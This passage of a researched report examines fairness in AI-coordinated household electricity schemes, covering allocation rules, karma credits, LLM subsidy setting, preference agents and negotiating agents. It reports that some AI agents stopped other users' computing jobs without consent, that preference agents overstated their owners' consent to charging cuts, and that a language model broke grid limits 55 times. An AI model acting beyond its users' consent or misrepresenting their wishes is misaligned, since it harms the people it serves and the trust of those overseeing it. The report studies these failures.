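| Sum (α = 0) | 10 and 0 | £30 and £0 | £30 | 0% |
| α = 0.5 | 6 and 4 | £18 and £8 | £26 | 13% |
| Nash welfare (α = 1) | 5 and 5 | £15 and £10 | £25 | 17% |
| Max-min | 4 and 6 | £12 and £12 | £24 | 20% |

The *price of fairness* is the share of the largest possible total that is lost under a given rule. Li and colleagues also measure the *price of efficiency*, which is how far the worst-off household falls below what it would get under max-min. This shortfall is 100 per cent when the rule maximises the sum and 17 per cent when it maximises Nash welfare.

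Max-min depends heavily on the unit used to measure benefit. Measured in wellbeing, an hour was worth 5 units to A and 10 to B. With these figures, max-min would give A six hours and forty minutes, because A gains less from each hour and needs more hours to reach the same wellbeing as B. Nash welfare would still give each of them five hours, because its ranking doesn't depend on the unit.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) defends Nash welfare as the only rule that meets two conditions when nobody can compare one person's satisfaction with another's, but gains can be measured from a fallback that is worst for everyone. The first condition is that the rule always prefers a plan that is better for someone and worse for nobody. The second is that its ranking of two plans depends only on how people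 fare under those two.

The choice of fallback can restore the advantage of owning equipment. Theories of bargaining measure each side's gain from what it would have if talks failed. If A owns a battery that would earn it £6 outside the scheme, A's gain is £3 for each hour it gets, minus £6, and the product of the two sides' gains is largest when A gets six hours and B gets four. Household number 4 on the invented street gains nothing under any plan, so the product is always zero, and the software would have to leave that household out before it could rank the plans.

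de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, reviewed research on local electricity networks and found no clear way to choose α or to tell how much a change in it would alter the result. Some of the methods they cover use thresholds instead. For example, a coordinator might help households below a certain level until this costs too much in lost efficiency, and then maximise the total. The grid operator usually bears the price of fairness, through higher costs or less renewable power. Well-placed customers can bear it too, for instance when solar owners near a substation export less so that those at the far end of the line can export as much.

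### Equal energy, equal prices or equal gains

A regulator could also let the aggregator maximise profit but limit how unequal the results may be. Chen and colleagues compare three such limits:

- *Energy fairness* means that every home supplies the same share of its capacity.
- *Price fairness* means that every home receives the same price per unit.
- *Utility fairness* means that every home gains the same amount after its costs.

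The regulator can enforce each rule partly or fully. At an enforcement level of 0.4, for example, the gap between homes may be at most 60 per cent of what it would be if profit were the only goal.

In one case of Chen and colleagues' pricing model, two homes had capacities of 4 and 8 kWh, and the aggregator resold 6 kWh at 13p per kWh. The table shows what full enforcement would do in this case, with the less flexible home first in each pair.

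| Rule | Energy supplied (kWh) | Price (p per kWh) | Household gains (p) | Total household gain (p) | Profit (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 2 and 4 | 10 and 8 | 2 and 8 | 10 | 26 |
| Energy fairness | 2 and 4 | 10 and 8 | 2 and 8 | 10 | 26 |
| Price fairness | 1 and 5 | 9 and 9 | 0.5 and 12.5 | 13 | 24 |
| Utility fairness | 3 and 3 | 11 and 7 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 9 | 24 |

Energy fairness changes nothing here because each home already supplies half its capacity. Price fairness makes the less flexible home worse off. With no rule, that home gets 10p a unit and the other gets 8p, and a single price has to fall between the two. At 9p, the less flexible home sells half as much as before and earns less on each unit, while the other home sells more and earns more on each unit.

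Chen and colleagues prove that in their two-home model price fairness never helps the less flexible home, and that strict enforcement can drive that home out. If the capacities were 2 and 10 kWh, the aggregator would do best to offer both homes 7.5p. The less flexible home would then sell nothing, because giving up its first unit costs it 10p.

Chen and colleagues prove that a regulator can have all three kinds of fairness at once only when the price is so low that nobody sells any energy, which leaves the aggregator with no profit. At any higher single price, the more flexible home supplies more energy and gains more.

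They then applied the rules to 1,233 households from iFlex, an experiment in which Norway's grid operator, Statnett, charged homes between 2 and 30 kroner per kilowatt-hour at certain hours on selected winter days. They divided the homes into three groups by their normal consumption between noon and one o'clock, and treated that consumption as each home's capacity. The groups that used more also had more high-income households. The simulated aggregator paid one price per group and bought 80 per cent of what all the homes would normally use, as it might in an extreme shortage.

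| Rule, fully enforced | Total household gain | Profit | Household gains plus profit | Nash welfare | Homes that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy fairness | +11.91% | −0.69% | +0.50% | Fell | Highest consumption |
| Price fairness | +29.42% | −2.32% | +0.68% | Fell | Highest consumption |
| Utility fairness | +50.47% | −6.45% | −1.06% | Rose | Lowest consumption |

The large rises in household gains start from a small base. The percentages imply that, without any rule, the households together gained only about 10 kroner for every 100 kroner of profit the aggregator made. Utility fairness changed these amounts to about 16 kroner for the households and 94 for the aggregator.

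The total is also a poor guide to who benefits. Equal prices raised the total by 29 per cent even though the homes with the lowest consumption lost.

The results for energy fairness reversed when the aggregator needed only 30 per cent of normal use. The rule now helped less flexible homes and lowered the total. A regulator who adopted it after studying ordinary evenings could therefore find that it favoured richer homes in a crisis. Under price fairness, the homes with the lowest consumption sold nothing. Utility fairness brought them into the scheme, but total household gains fell.

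Utility fairness has two possible drawbacks, though it otherwise looks like the best of the three rules for poorer homes. First, using normal consumption as capacity assumes that a home could give up everything it usually uses, so a draughty flat with electric heaters would count as very flexible. Second, the rule equalises gains partly by buying more from the less flexible home, which supplies 3 kWh instead of 2 in the small example. The tenant could be paid better but spend more hours in the cold.

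### Credits that money cannot buy

All these rules still pay people in money, which is worth more to some than to others. *Flexible Electric Vehicle Charging with Karma* (Elokda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using karma credits instead. Everyone starts with the same number, and nobody can buy or sell them. Each hour, drivers at a charging station bid some of their credits. The highest bidders charge their cars and give up the credits they bid, which the station then shares equally among all its users, whether or not they are there.

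Suppose five neighbours share two chargers and hold nine credits each.

| Driver | Next trip | Bid | Result | Credits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Night shift, in two hours | 6 | Charges | 5 |
| Father of two | School run, battery nearly empty | 4 | Charges | 7 |
| Accountant | Long drive at the weekend | 2 | Waits | 11 |
| Student | Short trip tomorrow | 1 | Waits | 11 |
| Pensioner | None planned | 0 | Waits | 11 |

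The nurse and the father pay ten credits between them, and each of the five neighbours receives two. The total stays at 45 credits, so the neighbours can repeat the auction indefinitely. Any of the three who waited can outbid the nurse tomorrow.

People have a reason to bid low when they don't need much, because a credit spent tonight won't be there on a worse night. Elokda, Censi and colleagues show this with a simpler scheme. Everyone gets one token to use on either of two days, and each day has room for half of them. On each day, a person is equally likely to have a minor need or an urgent one. Suppose meeting a minor need is worth 1 and meeting an urgent one is worth 5. The temptation to bid for a minor need on the first day is greatest if nobody else bids that day and everyone else bids on the second. Even then, the person should wait. Bidding at once is certain to bring 1, while waiting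 gives an even chance of meeting a need worth 3 on average, for an expected value of 1.5. Honest bidding is the best choice whatever others do, as long as an urgent need is worth more than three times a minor one.

In the charging study, Elokda and colleagues simulated a station that could serve a quarter or a third of its users at a time. Drivers waited longest past their deadlines under first come, first served, and least when the station always served the earliest deadline first. Karma came in between, but it greatly reduced the wait for drivers with urgent trips, so it gave the best average result when urgency was taken into account. The comparison favors the deadline rule because it assumes that drivers report their deadlines honestly.

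Real people can use such credits, though not perfectly. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, recruited 400 people online and put them in groups of 20. In each of 50 rounds, software paired people at random to bid for one resource, which was worth more to them in some rounds than in others. Ninety per cent did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the rest had stopped taking part. The main mistake was bidding too much when the need was low. Berriaud, Frazzoli and colleagues (2024), in *To Spend or to Gain*, explain that bidding is hard to learn because the credits have no value outside the auction, so people have to work out what a credit is worth as well as how to spend it. Equal budgets do little for a household that never bids, which is one reason to let software bid for people.

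The simulated drivers differed only in their current circumstances, but the households on the street differ in more lasting ways. The family at number 1 can run on its battery most evenings, save its credits and win the auction whenever it wants to, although the simulations limit this by capping each user's balance at 18 credits. The tenant needs heat every cold evening and would spend credits as fast as they came in. Karma helps people on days when they need more than they usually do, so it offers nothing extra to someone whose need is always high. A person on an oxygen concentrator would need a guaranteed supply outside the auction.

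Some schemes need no currency. In *Cooperative Flexibility Exchange*, Khalid and Pournaras (2025) simulate software that gives each home time slots for running its appliances and then lets homes swap slots. Swapping made people more comfortable and spread the comfort more evenly, without making the grid less efficient. However, a home can swap only if it has a slot that another home wants.

### How American food banks bid for food

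The best real example of a special currency comes from Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks. It used to put the food banks in a queue, generally ordered by the number of poor people in each region. According to the American Economic Association, the charity knew little about what each food bank was already getting from local donors, so some ended up far better stocked than others.

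In 2005 it began to let food banks bid every day for truckloads, using a currency called shares, as Prendergast (2017) describes in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*. Spent shares go back to the food banks, so when a large one pays a fortune for frozen chicken, smaller ones have more to spend the next day. Many directors had feared that a market would favour the privileged. According to Works in Progress' *How market design can feed the poor*, one told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." Within half a year, 97 per cent of food banks had won at least one load, according to The Week's *What happens when America's Soviet-style food banks embrace free-market economics?*

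In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) reports that under the new system small food banks obtained 72 per cent more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. He estimates that the system raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year, and saved another $16 million a year because food travelled shorter distances. Donations of food also rose by more than 100 million pounds.

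The currency may explain only part of the improvement. The economist Altmann estimates that the change was worth as much as 32.7 per cent more food, but finds that most of the gain came from offering food in batches instead of one load at a time. A queue that offered several loads at once might have achieved some of this gain without shares.

Households would also find bidding harder than food banks do. A food bank has staff who can watch the auction every day, and it can store tins for a bad month, whereas a tenant can't store much heat. Food banks that serve more poor people receive more shares. Doing the same for electricity would require measuring each household's need, which karma's equal budgets were meant to avoid.

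### Minimum service and bill protection

A temperature floor protects people without requiring the aggregator to estimate how much they want anything. If the aggregator may not turn down heating in any room at or below 18 °C, it can't turn down the tenant's heater at 17 °C, but it can still lower the couple's room from 19 °C to 18 °C. This rule requires a thermometer in each home but no information about income. However, the tenant loses the £3.20, and if the couple override the software again, the aggregator has to find its last 1.6 kW somewhere else and may have to pay more for it.

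The level of a floor matters as much as having one. Chen and colleagues mention Base Power, an American company that leases batteries to households and never drains them below 20 per cent, so that each home has some backup power. If a battery holds 10 kWh, that 2 kWh reserve would run a few lights for days, but a 0.3 kW oxygen concentrator for less than seven hours.

Other protections limit the bill instead of the discomfort. Dell (2026) recommends *shadow bills*, which show customers what they would have paid on another tariff, in *How to make time-of-use electricity rates work for everyone*, written for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. Californian utilities had to send these for at least a year before they moved a customer to a time-of-use price. If the customer then paid more over the first 12 months than they would have on the old tariff, the utility had to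 credit the difference. For example, a customer who paid $1,260 instead of $1,200 received a $60 credit.

This removes the financial risk of trying a new tariff, but only for a year. Someone who can't change when they use electricity will pay the extra $60 in the second year unless they switch back, so Dell also wants a free and easy way to leave. A shadow bill also doesn't measure comfort or health.

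California also exempts some low-income households, older people and customers with medical needs from automatic enrolment. The case for exemption is strong for customers with medical needs but less clear for low-income households. In the Spanish data, the poorest fifth of households paid slightly less under time-of-use prices than under a flat price, so a blanket exemption could cost some poor households money. These households could use a shadow bill to decide whether to join anyway.

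### Enrolment quotas and batteries for poorer homes

A quota changes who is in the scheme. The Californian utility PG&E has a virtual power plant that must draw at least 60 per cent of its participants from disadvantaged or low-income communities, according to Chen and colleagues. A rule like this would make an aggregator look for homes it might otherwise ignore, and would supply its software with data about them.

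But a quota for participants doesn't guarantee them a proportionate share of the benefits. Suppose a scheme of 100 homes meets the 60 per cent target with 60 homes that each supply 0.5 kWh per event, while the other 40 have batteries and supply 5 kWh each. If every kWh earns the same price, the 60 homes get 13 per cent of the payments. A quota by community can also count a rich household that lives in a poor area. And an aggregator could meet the target by posting smart plugs to people like the tenant.

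A battery would help the tenant more. On the January evening, the aggregator needed 1.6 kW from the tenant for two hours, or 3.2 kWh. A small battery could have supplied this while the heater stayed on. The tenant would have earned the same £3.20, and the software would not have needed any information about the tenant's income or preferences.

Few tenants could buy such a battery, so someone else would have to own it. Under a lease like Base Power's, the household avoids the purchase price and the company runs the battery. Whether the tenant still gets the £3.20 depends on the contract. If the company kept all of it, the room would still be warm, but the tenant would earn nothing while the family at number 1 kept earning from equipment it owns.

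A utility could instead buy the batteries and recover the cost from everyone's bills. Suppose it has 1,000 customers and puts 50 batteries in low-income homes at £5,000 each. Spread over ten years, this costs each customer, including number 4, £25 a year. Customers without a battery save money only if the batteries cut spending on power stations, cables and fuel by more than £25 per customer a year. Otherwise, the scheme still benefits 50 low-income households, but other low-income households help pay for it.

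Installation can also go wrong, as it did in the Sunshine Saver trial in British social housing. Private tenants need their landlord's permission for the work.

### A language model that sets the subsidy

Software could also adjust support several times a day. In *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity*, Jadhav and More (2026) simulate a winter day in a Budapest neighbourhood where homes trade electricity with each other. Every six hours, a language model receives an anonymous summary of current prices, how much of their income households spend on energy, how unequal those shares are and how many homes struggle to afford heating. Under instructions to reduce inequality in energy costs without raising the total, it then sets a price ceiling and floor, the weight of a subsidy for low-income homes and a carbon allowance for each household. Trading software works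 within these limits.

Jadhav and More compared the model against no intervention and against a simple rule. The rule lowers the price ceiling as inequality rises and raises the subsidy when more households are behind on their bills.

| | No intervention | Simple rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality in energy costs as a share of income (Gini index) | 0.351 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| Average energy cost as a share of income | 24.7% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
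| Low-income homes with high energy costs | 14.8 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| Daily bill | €148.00 | €135.70 | €120.30 |

The model clearly beat the simple rule on cost. Its advantage on inequality was not robust across the five simulated populations, and the rule alone achieved almost half of the model's reduction in inequality. Residents may value a rule they can read and check more than the model's remaining advantage.

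The grid's limits were violated 55 times when the language model controlled the trades directly, but never when a separate program checked the planned trades against those limits and scaled them back where necessary.

Larger models did not always perform better. A model with 0.8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, achieved 92 per cent of the largest model's improvement in equality with about a twenty-fourth of the energy. A reasoning model with 27 billion parameters achieved only 31 per cent. On 90 per cent of decisions, its reasoning reached the length limit before it produced usable settings, so the system fell back on its defaults. In a real neighbourhood, households could have lost part of their subsidy as a result.

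Jadhav and More simulate one day, using invented households based on Hungarian statistics, and they give every household a battery to trade with. Their results therefore show how a subsidy might work once everyone has equipment, but we can infer little from them about a street where the tenant has only a heater and the household at number 4 has nothing to trade.

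## Representing people whose behaviour says too little

A coordinator can protect the worst-off household only if it knows which household that is. The tenant's record doesn't show how cold the room feels. The coordinator could ask, but people would soon stop answering if it asked every household about every evening. Software would have to guess most of the answers, so it matters which households the coordinator asks and how well the software guesses for the rest.

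### Choosing whom to ask

A language model can guess from a short profile which of two plans a person would prefer. These guesses cost much less than real answers, but they are less accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding which guesses to replace with real answers when a developer can afford only a few.

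The method gives each person a score for how well the model predicts them, which is one minus the average squared error of its guesses. If the model puts the chance that the tenant would refuse a cut at 0.1 and the tenant refuses, the error is 0.9 and its square is 0.81. A real answer removes the error for that question. For every question it has not yet asked, the software estimates how much an answer would add to total welfare, which here means how accurately the data represent people and not how warm they are:

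gain ≈ (expected squared error / M) × w × (U + ε)^(ρ − 1)

*M* is the number of questions on each person's list, *w* is the person's weight, *U* is their current score and ε is a constant, 0.5 in the experiments. The lower ρ (rho) is, the more the method favours people with low scores, whom the model predicts badly. At a ρ of 1 the last factor has no effect. The software asks the question with the largest gain, updates that person's score and repeats until the budget runs out. Ding and colleagues prove that no other set of questions of the same size would do better by the software's own estimates.

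Suppose the tenant's score is 0.7, the couple's is 0.9, and one more question would remove the same amount of error from either. At a ρ of −5, which Ding and colleagues used in their main tests, asking the tenant is worth 2.5 times as much as asking the couple. If the developer gave the couple twice the tenant's weight, the tenant would still come first at this ρ, but the couple would come first at a ρ of 1.

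Ding and colleagues then trained a small language model on the mixture of AI guesses and true answers. With true answers to 20 per cent of the comparisons, it closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap between training only on AI guesses and training only on true answers. The best rival method closed 50 to 59 per cent. However, these training runs used invented people, so they didn't test how the method handles answers from people who are tired or in a hurry. They also tested the choice of questions on real opinion surveys, but did not test the training that way.

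The weight *w* is called application-designated priority, and the designer decides who gets it. In the paper's example, a tutoring program gives more weight to pupils who like to work through a problem step by step. In the experiments, a random tenth of the people had priority. At a ρ of 1, doubling their weight sent more than a third of the questions to them and raised their scores by 9 to 10 percentage points, while the average score and the scores of the worst-predicted people fell. An energy company could give priority to customers with medical needs or to battery owners, who earn it the most money, and the formula would work equally well for either group.

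Some weighting may still be necessary. Ding and colleagues prove that maximising average accuracy can leave one group below an acceptable level even when the budget could bring every group up to it, and that some set of weights avoids this. Someone has to decide what level is acceptable. The weights also mattered much less after training than before it. In the two collections where the researchers compared four settings of *w* and ρ, the trained model's scores for people in its data differed by at most 0.13 points between settings. Using this method instead of choosing questions at random made a difference of at least 0.37 points.

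The method can't measure the model's true error before asking a question, so it estimates the error by comparing the model's guess with those of three larger models. If the first model gives a 5 per cent chance that the tenant would refuse a cut and the others average 50 per cent, the expected squared error is 0.45 and the question goes near the top of the list. If all four models give 5 per cent, the expected error is 0.05 and the software will probably never ask. So if the models are all wrong in the same way about people who don't complain, the tenant's record would stay as it is. Household number 4 has no profile, so it isn't on the list.

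### Agents that people help to build

A *preference agent* is an AI model instructed to answer or act as a particular person would. It could respond to the aggregator all winter without bothering the tenant, if it represented the tenant's preferences accurately. Letting people correct their own agents is one way to make this more likely. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) tried this approach with twelve people in the United Kingdom.

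The participants first completed a survey about their values, personality, home and attitudes, and GPT-5 turned each person's answers into a description. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description, responded to three energy scenarios and compared their responses with the agent's. If the responses differed substantially, software added the person's explanation to the description and the agent responded again.

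People added facts that a meter could not record. One said of their old windows, "I would rather be cold and have beautiful windows." Another warned that advice to turn the heating down could be a problem because of their health condition. By the end, ten of the twelve people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed.

Fell then put five new scenarios to the participants and, separately, to their agents. Some agents agreed with their owners nearly every time, and others hardly ever. People sometimes chose neither side, but the agents never did, and the agents more often answered "strongly". When a question asked for a number, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered near the middle of the scale. The agents matched their owners best on questions where most people agreed with each other, which required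 the least knowledge of the individual owner.

One scenario proposed slowing down car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the person opposed it. The interviews had not covered cars. People worried about needing their cars in an emergency, while the agents wrote about the benefits to the grid. An aggregator that relied on these agents for permission would have overestimated their owners' consent.

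Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine", because taking part made people trust their agents without making the agents reliable. Several things probably contributed. The interview tested only a few answers and usually stopped after a good one. People tend to accept general descriptions as specific to them (the Barnum effect) and to overvalue things they helped make. Some agents also sounded kinder than their owners. One participant wanted a cheaper tariff for poorer households to depend on the time of day, so that people would not "just sit and watch your TV all day". The agent pointed out how hard it can be for such households to shift their use to other times, and the participant said it had captured "everything that I would want".

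In one case, an agent opposed cheaper tariffs for poorer households, as its owner had in the interview, but the owner was neutral in the later survey. The owner may have learned something and changed their mind. Fell takes this possibility seriously, since few people have settled views on electricity tariffs, and the survey may not show what they "really" think either. But changing minds can't easily explain why the agents resembled each other so closely. No participant could have noticed this resemblance, because each saw only one agent.

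Twelve people are too few to show how common any of this is, and Fell ran no statistical tests. All twelve had used language models before, five were living comfortably and only two said they found it difficult to manage financially. His list of participants records no one with an electric car. Fell also used a single AI model, and the agents represented individuals although households share heating. The study therefore can't show whether agents serve poorer people worse.

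Participants wanted their agents to start by only giving advice, which would let them catch mistakes. But part of the agents' appeal was not having to think about energy, so many people would probably approve whatever the agent suggested. A stronger safeguard, which Fell also proposes, is to let an agent act only on the kinds of decision where tests have shown that it agrees with its owner. In this study, that would have stopped agents from making decisions about car charging.

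### How much a detailed profile adds

A much larger study suggests that Fell's results hold beyond his sample. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict their responses in 19 new studies. They compared 1,784 people with their "digital twins" on 164 outcomes, from sharing news articles to applying for jobs.

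| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 1 is perfect, and a guess that is off by one point on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. Adding hundreds of answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy. The correlation measures how well the twins captured differences between people on the same question, and the long profile improved it slightly.

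An earlier study that built agents from two-hour interviews reported much better results. Peng and colleagues explain that the earlier study calculated correlations across questions for each person, whereas theirs calculated them across people for each question. An agent can do well on the first measure just by giving popular answers. A coordinator needs the second kind of accuracy to choose between the tenant's heating and the couple's. The twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education, so the tenant's agent would probably be less accurate than the couple's.

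Matching a whole population is easier than matching an individual. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) create a varied group of invented agents and weight them so that their combined answers match part of a real survey. The weighted group predicted the rest of the survey 41 per cent better than simpler ways of prompting a model. If the original survey reached tenants, this method could help a regulator estimate how many of them would refuse a cold evening, but it couldn't identify which ones.

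A simulation can also include needs that don't show up in consumption data. Jadhav and More built their simulated Budapest households from survey data that included whether people were behind on their bills and whether they could keep their homes warm. Households that struggled to afford energy then used less heating in the simulation, which recorded why their consumption was low. A coordinator could ask everyone who joins its scheme the same two questions. That would take much less time than interviewing each person for an hour, and it would address the most important gap in the tenant's record.

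### Agents that speak for people in a discussion

Households could also send agents to argue about the rules. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 746 Americans and a different subject, how to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Each participant went through three processes in random order:

- In a *direct discussion*, the participant debated with four AI agents playing invented people.
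- With a *pluralistic agent*, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate.
- With a *single AI*, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, also using four simulated interviews.

| | Direct discussion | Pluralistic agent | Single AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 10 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Satisfaction questionnaire, standard deviations above single AI | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0 |
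| Procedural justice, standard deviations above single AI | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |

Direct discussion and agents did not differ significantly on procedural justice, which here means how fair and ethical people found the process. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. The 68 per cent figure matches the questionnaire results, but agents closed only a little over half of the satisfaction gap on the ten-point scale, and about 40 per cent in ratings that people gave during the process.

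Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, but so did most of Fell's participants. The comparison also included no discussion among humans. Anthis and colleagues asked whether people would prefer an agent or a discussion with other humans, and opinion was evenly split. Some participants felt powerless while the agent spoke for them, and one said, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

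The researchers measured the problem behind that complaint in thousands of debates between agents for simulated users. A user got more of what they wanted if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated figures or spoke later in each round. In a version that used only Google's Gemini models, every ten extra words per message brought the final budget 0.36 percentage points closer to the user's own. Each step down a ten-point cooperativeness scale brought it 0.34 points closer.

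If these effects simply add up, an agent told to write 100 words at a time and cooperate as little as possible gains its user about 6.5 points over one told to write five words and cooperate fully. Users gained roughly as much from taking part at all, since a group's budget was 6.2 points closer to its own members' wishes than other groups' budgets were. The couple, who override the software readily, might well give their agent firm instructions, while the tenant might tell theirs to be polite. The debate would then favour the same household as the override rule does.

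A coordinator could reduce this by fixing message length and rotating the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a limited number of turns to use at any point, though nobody has tested this yet.

Agents can also agree too easily. When the task was to write general rules for groups of AI agents, all 1,000 debates ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to dividing a budget, which forced the agents to make trade-offs. On the street, the agents might quickly agree that heating cuts should be "fair and transparent", but the coordinator would still have to find its last 1.6 kW.

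### One coordinator or an agent for every home

If each home has an agent, the agents could in principle settle the evening's cuts among themselves. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents that each served one user with a single AI coordinator that served everyone. The users shared a computing budget, a software release queue, a clinic's calendar or a group order such as a meal. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents could message each other.

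| Shared resource | Measure | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software releases | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the group orders, the coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had often not read the message containing the request.

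The clinic case most resembles the street case, because the clinic's calendar was full and an urgent patient could be seen only if someone else moved. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In the scenarios where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent had every relevant fact in 80 per cent of the cases that Opus 5's teams failed. Better evidence about the tenant would not help either if no agent was willing to disturb the couple.

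Separate agents don't have to do worse than a coordinator. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on what they heard from other callers and book before ending the call, success rose to 95 per cent, compared with the coordinator's 84. However, they had written those instructions to correct the teams' particular mistakes. In the computing-budget task, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value lifted teams of four and eight above the coordinator, but not the largest teams. Larger teams had trouble in general. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. An aggregator may serve thousands of homes, so it could face the same problem.

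A good total can also hide harm to individuals. In the computing scenarios, agents built on some GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a company that judged its agents only by the total would have reason to choose the ones that interfere.

*Worse Together* is good evidence that giving everyone an agent can leave a group worse off. It is much weaker evidence about inequality, because all the agents in a team used the same model and no user was richer than another. The paper's coordinator also had an advantage over the street's, because users told it their deadlines and what would happen if they missed them. The results favour a mixed arrangement in which each home's agent reports what the household needs and one coordinator decides by a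 rule that everyone can read.

### When some agents are better than others

Real households would not all have the same agent. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish between differences in whether people have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. The tenant might have a free agent and the family at number 1 an expensive one.

How much this matters depends on the task. Jonah and colleagues' appliance-scheduling models all came close to the best possible savings. Nobody was bargaining against them, so a cheap model could do almost as well as an expensive one.

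When AI agents bargain for people, a stronger model can get its user a better price. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, and in two of the four versions of the market, each person was randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker Claude model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one.

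People with weaker agents did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, while people with the stronger model rated theirs 4.05. Of 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in another, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. These were volunteers at an AI company trading things like ping-pong balls, so the size of the effect may not carry over to energy. But if the tenant's agent accepted £1 per kilowatt-hour when a better one could have got £1.20, the tenant would have no obvious way to find out. The gap may also be smaller elsewhere. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more than buyers did when both sides had strong agents.

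Giving everyone equally capable models would not remove the problem, because people differ in how well they instruct them. In an experimental market, *Agentic Interactions* (2026) found that results varied between people at least as much when agents negotiated for them as when people negotiated for themselves. It uses the term "machine fluency" for the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goals. The evidence on which instructions help is mixed. Telling agents to bargain aggressively made no significant difference in *Project Deal*, but uncooperative agents gained influence in the budget debates. Pushing too hard can lose a seller the sale, whereas an agent that does so in a debate still shapes the final budget.

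Agents could also narrow gaps. Sharp and colleagues mention filling in forms and claiming entitlements, which are hardest for people with little time or help. An agent might move the tenant to a cheaper tariff or apply for support with insulation, and neither would take heat from the couple. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that agents could weaken online platforms' power over their users. So personal agents seem most likely to reduce inequality when they help people get things without taking them from others, and to increase it when they compete over a fixed amount of power or money.

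Proposed remedies include a basic service for everyone and rules that match agents only with others of similar ability. Sharp and colleagues also discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice requires access to a good enough agent. A public agent is one way they consider providing it, but they warn that a single government supplier could weaken competition and lock people in. People with few other resources may also rely on an agent more, so its failures would hurt them more. An aggregator could give all its customers identical agents, but some of Fell's participants said they would not trust an agent from an energy supplier, whose interests differ from theirs.

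### What advocates and care workers know

Consumer advocates, nurses and debt advisers can supply evidence that a personal agent can't. Each of Fell's participants saw one agent, but an adviser who talks to hundreds of households could notice that people with prepayment meters rarely override a heating cut and often sit in the cold afterwards. Health workers in the Warm Home Prescription found patients whose low heating bills didn't show how much warmth they needed.

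Advisers and advocates have incomplete evidence too. An adviser meets those who ask for help, and the tenant, who never complains to the software, may not complain to an adviser either. An advocate for tenants in general doesn't know whether this tenant was cold last night. Their evidence is therefore better for deciding what to ask, and whom, than for answering on a household's behalf.

An advocate could correct the main weakness in Ding and colleagues' method. If every model predicts that the tenant doesn't mind the cold, the software calculates no benefit from asking. An advocate's report that silent customers are often cold would give the designer a reason to raise the tenant's weight, or to ask every household that has never overridden a cut whether it minds the cold.

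## Giving users a say in the rules and a way to challenge decisions

An aggregator can ignore an advocate's report unless users have some power over its rules. Users could have a say when the aggregator chooses the software's objective, categories, data or weights. Later, they could override or appeal a decision, or audit the results. Companies, regulators and researchers have tried or proposed procedures for all of these, though rarely for an AI coordinator.

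### Setting the objective

Canary Media's *What kind of virtual power plant would you choose?* reports that about 200 households in California will help design virtual power plants that put households' needs first. The organisers of this "Living Laboratory" want such schemes to grow much larger. If people stay away because they expect to lose comfort or control, a scheme designed by other households might attract them, but the project has yet to test this. People with free evenings are more likely to volunteer than the tenant on the invented street.

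Residents can also influence the objective by electing the people who set it. MCE, a public body that buys electricity for residents of four counties, runs a virtual power plant in Richmond, California (California Energy Commission, 2026). It has local elected officials on its board, and residents who dislike the plant's objective can vote them out, although few people base their vote for a councillor on heating cuts.

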